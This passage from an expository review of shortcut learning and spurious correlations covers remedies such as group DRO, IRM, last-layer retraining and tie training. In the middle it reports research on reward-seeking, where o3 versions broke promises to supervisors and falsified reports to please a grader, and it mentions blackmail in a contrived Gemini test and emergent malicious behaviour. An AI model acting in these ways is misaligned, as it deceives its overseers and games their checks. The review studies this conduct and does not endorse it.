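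In this model, a balanced pool makes the student worse. The student cannot copy how the teacher's answers depend on the background, so it learns the teacher's average response across the pool. That average is most accurate when the pool has the same mix as the teacher's training data. A balanced pool has more examples of the kind the teacher handles badly, and the student learns from the teacher's wrong answers on them.

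The student can end up worse than its teacher. If l is 0.4 and u is 0.1, the teacher's error on balanced test data is 0.01M and the student's is 0.09M. The student is better at ignoring noise in the labels, but a large enough M outweighs that advantage. If both models represent the background identically, the student inherits all of the teacher's error, whatever the pool contains.

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions by training only the last layer of five pretrained image networks on four datasets, including Waterbirds. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's advantage over it grew as the pool became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from biased data, that advantage shrank as the pool became more balanced, though the student beat the teacher on all four datasets when the pool had the same bias as the teacher's data. The pattern held for worst-group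 accuracy on the three datasets with a clear worst group.

These experiments did not involve language models, which usually learn from a teacher's full written answers. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that such answers can pass on a teacher's habits in ways that are hard to detect. They studied habits that Google's Gemini had after SFT, such as confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these habits, but deleting the prompts did not. A developer who removes only the answers that visibly contain a bad habit may therefore miss its cause.

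### Goals that matched only in training

A system can also learn the wrong goal when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

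This is called goal misgeneralisation. It is a concern in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because a capable system with the wrong goal could do more harm than one that stops working.

One wrong goal a language model could learn is to satisfy the grader. This is called reward-seeking, and people often confuse it with reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) says that a reward hacker gets a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, while a reward-seeker reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on that. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

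A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost but its leadership wants honesty. A second set of documents reversed the two preferences.
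2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that others wanted the same thing. It was then unclear from a change in behaviour whose preference the model was following.

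Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
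|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the 87% figure does not mean that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

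Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the four versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, the leadership or EU law. The results changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at learning from documents. But the increase was small or uncertain in some tests.

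All the evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may be less prone to reward-seeking, perhaps because it was trained differently, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

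### Why more varied training may not help

The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add training examples in which it fails. If the coin had been elsewhere in many of CoinRun's training levels, running to the right would have earned less reward than looking for the coin. Varied examples also weaken the correlation between an answer's length and its quality, or between a web-index label and the need to search.

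This remedy may not work for reward-seeking. Suppose a developer adds a task in which a dishonest answer looks better than an honest one, and the grader correctly rewards honesty. A reward-seeking model that predicts the grader's decision will answer honestly and receive the full reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that broader training may therefore leave reward-seeking in place.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning might even make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking came to dominate when training was varied enough, even if it was very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help researchers test such hypotheses on real models.

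A rough calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task could be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, each such trick could be reinforced only about ten times, while a strategy that works on every task could still be reinforced 1,000 times.

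But the same argument applies to arithmetic, careful reading and honesty, which are also useful in many environments. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that training on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. This is encouraging, but a model that had learned to anticipate graders could also do well on many such benchmarks.

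Whether a model learns reward-seeking or the intended behaviour as its general strategy probably depends on how easy each is to learn and how often the grader is wrong. Both earn the same reward when the grader is right, but reward-seeking earns more when the grader scores a convincing false answer above a true one. Adding varied tasks with unreliable grading could therefore make the problem worse.

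## Which remedies reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Remedies work best against a shortcut the developer knows about. A different training objective or a small amount of well-chosen data can then prevent much of the harm. A few methods don't require anyone to name the shortcut, but so far their gains have been modest or have come from very simple tests.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which replaces ERM's average loss with the loss of the worst group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a network with weights θ, training looks for the θ that minimises

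max over g of L_g(θ)

The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, equal at the start. After measuring a loss of ℓ_g on examples from group g, it makes the update

q_g ← q_g × exp(η ℓ_g)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The network's next step then counts each group's loss in proportion to its weight. Suppose there are four groups with weights of 0.25, η is 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 on each majority group and 2 on each minority group. After one round of updates, each minority group has a weight of 0.36 and each majority group has 0.14.

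This table compares worst-group accuracy on new examples after ERM and after group DRO:

| Dataset | How training was limited | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Not limited | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Not limited | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
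| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Not limited | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Without regularisation, a large network trained with group DRO can memorise the exceptions, as described earlier, which leaves little error to correct. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents memorisation, but the network can then no longer fit every example. Under these limits, ERM performs poorly on the rare groups, and group DRO improves accuracy on them. Average accuracy is slightly lower. On Waterbirds, it was 93.2% with group DRO and early stopping, compared with 97.3% with unregularised ERM.

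Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not for the examples the network later classifies. Before training on Waterbirds, someone has to suspect that the network will rely on the background and label the background in all 4,795 training images.

### Looking for features that work equally well everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires data from several sources, such as different hospitals, in which the strength of the spurious correlation varies. It doesn't require labels for the spurious feature. IRM aims to keep only features for which the same final-layer weights are best in every source.

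In the coloured digits described earlier, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. With logistic loss, the best weight for a single feature is the log-odds that it matches the label. For colour that is ln 9 = 2.20 in one source and ln 4 = 1.39 in the other, so no single weight is best in both. For shape it is ln 3 = 1.10 in both.

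The practical version of IRM adds a penalty to the loss L_e in each source e:

Σ [L_e + λ (dL_e/dw)²]

Here w is a multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. The derivative for a source is zero if scaling the output slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that source. A model that uses only colour, with the weight that minimises its average loss, has an average loss of 0.42 and derivatives of about −0.09 in one source and +0.09 in the other. A model that uses only shape has a loss of 0.56 and derivatives of zero. ERM therefore selects the colour model, but IRM selects the shape model if λ is above about 19.

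In the original experiment, colour usually indicated the wrong answer at test time. The model trained with ERM classified about 17% of the digits correctly and the one trained with IRM about 67%, close to the 75% limit for a model that uses only shape. If colour had matched the label equally often in both training sources, the penalty would not have discouraged the model from using colour. The 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues describes later methods that try to divide the data into sources automatically.

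IRM has done less well in broader tests. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared it and other methods with ERM on seven image datasets, tuning every method the same way. None beat ERM by more than about one percentage point on average, so some of the gains in earlier papers probably came from comparisons with poorly tuned ERM. However, many of these datasets test changes in style, such as from photos to sketches, which need not break a particular correlation.

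Tuning is also a problem for IRM. A developer who chooses λ by accuracy on held-out digits from the training sources will choose a low value, because colour predicts those labels better than shape does.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a network trained with ERM and retrained only its last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from about 75% to about 93%, which matched or beat methods that require much more computation.

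The last layer of a network only computes weighted sums of the features that earlier layers produce, so it can't create a new feature, such as a detector for webbed feet. If retraining only that layer is enough to classify a waterbird on land, the earlier layers must already have learned the core feature, the bird itself, and the last layer had given it too little weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked this without retraining, by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey:

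| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All backgrounds grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception could classify the birds once the misleading background was removed. But these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on pairs of small images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which one image was a simple digit that usually indicated the label and the other contained the core feature. When the digit was right in 95% or 99% of training examples, a new last layer could use the core feature almost as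 well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit was always right, retraining the last layer still worked if the core feature was another digit or an item of clothing, but worked less well if it was a photo of a car or truck.

The balanced images should be new to the network. Reusing training images gave considerably worse results, probably because the network had memorised some of them. The choice of images also matters, since a new last layer can make a model less robust. This happened when Radford and colleagues fitted one to CLIP using ImageNet.

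### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is to train the whole network on balanced data, either by discarding majority examples or by showing minority examples more often. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, quote worst-group results from an earlier study that compared several methods:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
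|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| Resampling to balance the groups | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.3% | 84.1% |

LISA blends pairs of training examples, such as two waterbirds on different backgrounds. Resampling scored within two points of group DRO on all three datasets. Group DRO's score on Waterbirds was more than seven points below the best result Sagawa and colleagues got with it in their own tests, so the details of training can matter more than the choice between resampling and group DRO.

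Balancing is harder for text, where almost any word or phrase could become a cue. In 2022 Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky argued that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation without also removing what the model is supposed to learn. Consider a dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive reviews, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative ones. Each of the four words appears equally often in both classes, so only pairs of words predict the answer. Some pairs in a real dataset will be spurious cues. Balancing all the pairs would remove those cues, but it would also make "not bad" as likely to be negative as positive. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest giving models more context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

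More examples from a group don't always help that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether all or none of its fine-tuning images came from them. But a skin-lesion model was almost ten percentage points less accurate on images from one collection if none of its fine-tuning images came from that collection. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted whether the group would benefit.

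Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the pretrained model's features separate the groups. If, among examples with the same right answer, the probability of any pattern of features differs by at most ε between two groups, then any last layer's accuracy on those examples also differs by at most ε between the groups. If ε is 0.02, the gap is at most two percentage points, whatever the mix of fine-tuning data. A developer can estimate this separation before paying for more data.

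These experiments changed how common a group was, but not necessarily how strongly it was correlated with the right answer, so they are better evidence about underrepresented groups in general than about shortcuts. For example, adding more photos of camels doesn't help a model that identifies camels by the sand around them if all the new camels are on sand too.

### Adding counterexamples

Training on counterfactual examples, which change the spurious feature but keep the correct label, targets the correlation directly. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tests this on a network that had learned to associate a small patch with automobiles. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed the network's answer 33.5% of the time. Further training on correctly labelled pictures of other things with the patch and automobiles without it reduced that rate to about 10% and raised accuracy on automobiles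 from 48.3% to 80.5%.

The experiment was easy to set up because the researchers had added the patch themselves and could paste it onto any picture. It is much harder to change which hospital an X-ray appears to come from while leaving everything else in the image the same. Too many counterexamples can also teach a new shortcut, as may have happened to the vision-language model fine-tuned on pictures in which the obvious answer was usually wrong.

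### Keeping an unwanted trait out of a language model

Fine-tuning a language model on code with security flaws can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests adding an instruction during fine-tuning that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then using the model without it. The instruction already makes flawed code more likely, so there is less pressure to change the model's default behavior. This resembles gradient starvation, in which learning an easy feature leaves little gradient for learning others, except that the developer can remove the easy feature, the instruction, after training.

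The treated models very rarely showed the trait without such an instruction, but they had still learned it. The prompt "You are evil" brought the malicious behaviour back fairly easily. Prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code", also did so to some degree. The method therefore restricts when the trait appears, but an ordinary request can still trigger it if it closely resembles the training prompt.

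Another approach is to remove a concept from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues did this with directions in that activity that correspond to unwanted concepts. If h is the activity at some layer and v is a direction of length 1, they replaced h with

h − (h·v)v

For example, if the unwanted direction v is (0, 1), activity of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), so training can't reduce the loss by making the model rely on that direction. The method made misaligned answers about ten times rarer without changing the fine-tuning data. A person still has to examine the directions and decide which concepts are unwanted, and the method could miss a concept that the model also represents in another direction.

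### Finding harmful examples by their gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to detect the training examples that teach a shortcut. Their method compares the change that each example would make to the model's weights, g, with the change that would improve accuracy on a trusted validation set, g_V. It also measures R, the share of the example's gradient that comes from its final answer instead of its reasoning steps. The score is

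S = max(0, 0.3 − cos(g, g_V)) + max(0, R − 0.5)

and the example's weight in training is exp(−3S). An example with a cosine of −0.2 and an R of 0.8 gets a score of 0.8 and a weight of only 0.09. The method also removes parts of the gradients that it judges harmful.

The tests used a very small language model and three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to judge whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70% of the training examples followed a different rule, which was whether the first number is at least 5. Averaged over the three tasks, these were the accuracies on new examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer:

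| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.4% |
| IRM | 34.4% |
| Group DRO | 36.0% |
| Removing examples that harm validation accuracy | 47.7% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 87.9% |

The gain is large, but the training data were unusual. A shortcut that answers "yes" for 7 + 1 is wrong, so much of the task was to detect false labels. The method also had 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule, a quarter as many as in the training set. A developer with that many trustworthy examples could train on them directly, and comparing the method with that simpler remedy would show how much the gradient scores add.

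### Correcting answers without retraining

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, correct a model's answers while it runs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether each patient had a given disease. Gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis of all 16 diseases, yet swapping one gender word changed the answer in 10% to 54% of cases, depending on the disease.

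Their method estimates from the activity at each layer whether the model is leaning towards "yes" or "no". It then compares an early layer with the last one:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough, the method strengthens that answer.
- If both favour "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes the model towards "no".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

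The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and turned 1.3% of the right ones wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7% of the wrong answers but turned 47.5% of the right ones wrong. A constant push towards "yes" or "no" did more harm than good at every strength tested, so the method was not just offsetting a general preference for one answer.

Without any input identifying gender as the problem, the method corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on the gender word and only 4.9% of those that didn't. Its effect on the shortcut was still limited, because swapping the gender word changed 21.5% of answers, down from 25.1%. The figure fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension but rose for two other diseases. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, on medical text, and the method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers.

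### Training for indifference between equally good answers

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose that preference training should also include ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features such as length. They label one answer in each tie as the winner at random. If the model scores one answer m points above the other, its average loss on the tie is

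½ ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ ln(1 + eᵐ)

which is lowest when m is zero. The two answers are equally good, so the model can reach zero by giving less weight to the features that differ, without changing how it judges quality.

Consider again the reward model that gave 1.10 points for better content and 1.39 for greater length. Suppose the developer adds ties between long and short answers with equally good content. These are the new best-fitting scores:

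| Share of ties in the data | Points for better content | Points for greater length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With 25% ties, a short answer with better content already scores higher than a long one with worse content. Adding more of the original data would not have this effect. Moya and colleagues prove for a simplified model that a spurious feature generally keeps some weight even with unlimited preference data. This happens if better answers tend to have more of the feature or if it correlates with a core feature.

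They also trained Llama-3.2-1B to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size were spuriously correlated with the better choice. Ordinary preference training gave 92.3% accuracy on familiar data but 64.2% when the correlations were reversed. Training with ties gave 92.4% and 86.7%.

Training on a tie has little use if the model already rates both options equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the ties on which a model trained without ties has the strongest preference. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie against the bias instead of at random. This cancels the average advantage of a style, but doesn't remove the effect of a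 correlation between style and content.

In principle, ties can weaken a shortcut that nobody has identified, because two equally good answers usually differ in many ways. The experiments don't fully test this, since the researchers built the ties using spurious features they already knew.

The method also depends on good judgements of quality. If a judge overrates length and declares a padded answer equal to a better short one, training on that tie would teach the model that extra length makes up for worse content. According to a reply in a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, ties can't correct errors that even the best available judge makes, but they can still reduce reliance on cues that fool only a more careless judge.

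### When nobody has named the shortcut

Some methods try to find the exceptions to a shortcut automatically. Just Train Twice trains a weak model first, then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, on the assumption that the weak model relied on a shortcut. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) compares it on an NLI dataset with a method that is given a list of possible shortcut features. Both reduced errors, but the method with the list did better. Both helped less with a shortcut based on antonyms, which had few counterexamples in the training data. On Cao and colleagues' artificial tasks, Just Train Twice scored 19.0%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

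Errors in finding the exceptions carry over to the remedy. For instance, if group DRO used the labels that SpRAy gave the smiling faces in Delzer and Bender's test, it would give extra weight mainly to the wrong images.

Developers also need examples that contradict the shortcut to check whether a remedy has worked. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two such examples per minority group, so accuracy on a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to compare or tune methods.

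Most remedies need someone to name the spurious feature or supply examples that break the correlation. Even last-layer retraining, which can correct a network trained without any such examples, needs a few of them in the retraining data. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass, someone has to suspect that the network relies on the grass and find a photo of a cow somewhere else.

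## Does the problem fade as models become more capable?

Many well-known failures of language models fade as the models become more capable. But a model that is good at a task can reach the right answer despite a misleading cue, so a shortcut can stop causing errors without disappearing. So far there is better evidence that errors have become rarer than that models have stopped relying on spurious correlations.

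### The argument that scale is not enough

In 2022 Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that larger models and datasets might never eliminate causal confusion, in which a model is mistaken about what causes what. In their example, a person wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny. A model that has records of the person's clothes and purchases, but not of the weather, may treat wearing shorts as the cause of buying ice cream.

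*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a critical response to their essay, quotes the numbers they used. A person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time if it is sunny and 25% of the time if it isn't. Suppose the training data contain equally many people in shorts from two towns, and that the days were sunny for 80% of them in the first town and 20% in the second (these proportions are invented). The share who buy ice cream is then

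- 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77% in the first town
- 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 25% = 38% in the second town
- 57.5% in the pooled data.

If the model's only information is that someone is wearing shorts, it minimises its average loss by predicting 57.5%. This prediction is 19.5 points too low in the first town and 19.5 points too high in the second. A billion more records from the same towns would only make the 57.5% more precise. Records from a third town would change the pooled figure, but it would still be wrong wherever the weather differed from the average.

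The mistake is more serious when a model chooses actions. Wearing shorts is a fair sign that someone will buy ice cream, but a seller who hands out free shorts will not sell more ice cream. Kirk and Krueger suspected that the true effect of shorts might even be slightly negative, because people in shorts are cooler. They worried about models that learn to predict from fixed data and then act in the world, where their actions can create situations the data did not cover.

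High benchmark scores don't refute this argument. Kirk and Krueger thought causal confusion was likely to stop scaled-up models from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to stop them from becoming highly competent. They thought the most important uncertainty was whether fine-tuning could correct spurious correlations learned in pretraining.

### Replies to the argument

The researcher Owain Evans replied that pretraining text contains a lot of explicit causal knowledge, both general lessons (correlation is not causation) and particular facts (the moon causes tides). A model that learned all this could make reasonable guesses about unfamiliar situations. Evans added that he had learned most of his science from books and papers, without running experiments.

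One of the essay's authors agreed that imitating human discussions of causes would require some causal reasoning, but doubted that the reasoning would be robust. The author was more sceptical that a model's internal processing would use what the model had learned from text about causes. When Evans pointed to GPT-3's success on mathematical word problems, the author answered that doing well on one set of problems is different from doing mathematics robustly.

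Evans also expected that pretraining followed by a smaller amount of reinforcement learning would probably make up for models not experimenting as children do. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively, so current models are a poor test of Kirk and Krueger's argument, which was mainly about training on fixed data.

A second objection, from the critical response that quotes the numbers, is that a deep network can infer a variable that nobody recorded, such as a hidden factor behind shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. In the two-town example, suppose the model also has the records of ten earlier people in shorts from the same town, eight of whom bought ice cream. That result is about 39 times as likely in the first town as in the second. If the model has learned both towns' rates, it can be about 97.5% sure that it is dealing with the first town, and it will predict 76%, close to the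 correct 77%. Web pages provide this kind of context because most of the sentences on a page share a writer, a place and a subject.

The authors answered that a model trained on fixed data can generate hypotheses about hidden variables, but cannot determine which are right without labels or data from interventions. The critic had mentioned Gregor Mendel, who discovered the factors behind heredity without being able to observe them. The authors replied that Mendel needed to intervene to discover them, which he did by crossing pea plants.

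This answer is more convincing for actions than for predictions. In the example, ten earlier records are enough to correct the forecast, even though nobody labelled the towns. But those records can't show whether giving someone a pair of shorts would make them buy ice cream.

Another commenter argued that larger models should discard causal confusions because shallow patterns compress the data poorly. As in Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity bias, a longer rule is worth learning once there are enough data. In the example, knowing the weather reduces the uncertainty per record from about 0.98 bits to 0.64, so with enough records, a rule for working out the weather would save more bits than it takes to describe.

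However, the rule does not help compress the data if they contain no clue to the weather. Compression also does not favor dropping a cue that is never wrong in the training data. Kirk and Krueger had considered a similar idea in their essay, that a good causal model might eventually be the simplest explanation of the data. They called it speculative but did not dismiss it.

One commenter in the discussion objected that ERM learns shortcuts even when the data contain counterexamples, as in Waterbirds. A reply defending the essay made the testable prediction that more data and computing power would solve most such cases, but not those where conditions change in ways the training data do not cover.

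One of the essay's examples fits this prediction. When asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew a red sign in eight of ten pictures. Kirk and Krueger suggested that stop signs in its training images were almost always red. A commenter blamed the training of CLIP, a component of DALL-E 2, because CLIP rarely had to distinguish two scenes that differed only in which object had which colour, and expected the failure to disappear once training included more such comparisons. On either explanation, the training data lacked the examples that would have corrected the mistake.

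### Retesting published findings

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend in each effect by model release date. They compared the trend's value in September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

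A relative effect of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains. For example, suppose a paper found that models choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, 20 points above chance. The finding would expire when the trend fell to 54%, 4 points above chance.

By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight (16%) persisted and three (6%) had grown stronger. One of the expired findings, from 2023, was that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented any when given the same prompts.

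Most of the 50 findings have little to do with shortcuts, but at least five plausibly involve one. For each of these, this table gives the cue that might be replacing the core feature. The judges are language models that grade answers.

| Finding | Possible misleading cue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models miss facts in the middle of a long text | Position in the text | Expired |
| Models abandon right answers when challenged | The user's disagreement | Expired |
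| Judges prefer longer answers | Length | Weakened |
| Judges prefer their own answers | Familiar style | Strengthened |
| Models' praise follows the user's preference | The user's opinion | Strengthened |

The findings that no longer hold were mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, while those that still hold mostly concerned preferences and judgement. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), likewise found that greater capability did not reduce models' bias towards their own answers when judging, and could make it worse.

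One possible reason is that training corrects some mistakes more easily than others. A program can check whether a model found the right fact in a long document, so training can penalise a model that looks only at the beginning and end. It is much harder to check whether an essay was overpraised. If the human or model graders share the bias, more training could strengthen it. This explanation would fit the earlier evidence on answer length, but neither study tested it.

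Queen and Zou's results may overstate how much models have improved in general. The original tests were public and widely discussed, so newer models may have trained on the questions or close copies of them. Developers also have an incentive to fix well-known, embarrassing failures. A model could learn to count the letters in "strawberry" and still miscount in a less famous word. A finding can also expire in the overall trend while the effect remains strong in some models.

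Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat an old failure as a fact about language models in general. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a sentence such as "Large language models achieve 68%" turns one result into a claim about a changing population. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 paper which reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on several kinds of exam question, but which had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Much of the evidence on shortcuts in language models comes from GPT-4o or older models, so it is more useful for explaining how shortcuts work than for estimating how common they are now.

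Trick questions have also become less effective. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions, including puzzles worded to mislead. Nine non-specialists averaged 83.7%. Its team used to state on the website that this was higher than any model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but has since crossed that out.

### Does mastering a task make a model consistent?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that once models master a task, their answers stay the same when a question is reworded. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. Each question came in 24 versions. Some versions paraphrased the question, while others changed the worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the model's output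 or details such as spacing.

A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Across the combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On the film reviews, accuracy ranged from 95% to 97% and consistency from 81% to 94%.

An accurate model will agree with itself fairly often by chance, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated a baseline. If each answer has an independent probability p of being right, the probability that all 24 are right is

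p²⁴

This is 38% when p is 0.96 and less than 1% when p is 0.80. For the film reviews, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, well below the models' actual consistency.

This baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes that every question is equally hard. A model that always gets the same four out of 100 questions wrong has an accuracy of 96% and a consistency of 100%. Beating the baseline therefore shows that a model's mistakes are concentrated on particular questions, which would be true of almost any model that isn't guessing.

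A model that uses a shortcut would also give consistent answers. On 24 slightly altered versions of each familiar photo, the background rule for cows and camels would be 100% consistent, against a baseline of 29%, but would still call every cow on sand a camel. Rewording reveals a shortcut only if it changes the cue, and light rewording usually leaves cues such as topic and length largely intact.

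Accuracy is also a less reliable guide to consistency when the task stays the same. The larger and smaller versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, differed by one point in accuracy on a set of yes/no reading questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. Part of the 92.4% figure must come from some datasets being much easier than others, which raises both accuracy and consistency on them.

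Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis and that models are already reliable enough to use on older tasks. The study supports this for the kinds of rewording it tested, at least in the open-weight models it covered. It does not justify skipping tests in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer.

### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

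Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark contains 544 questions that people find easy, some of them about images. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

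The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations in a family of questions, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The weakest models failed this stricter test on most families.

Among the best models, occasional unrelated errors could account for most of the fall from about 97% to 86%, because the lower score requires several right answers in a row. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

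A shortcut should instead make a model fail the same kind of question repeatedly. The top five models each gave at least one right answer in every family. But a model could still fail one variation every time because only that variation contains a misleading cue. Finding such cases would require looking at repeated answers to each variation separately.

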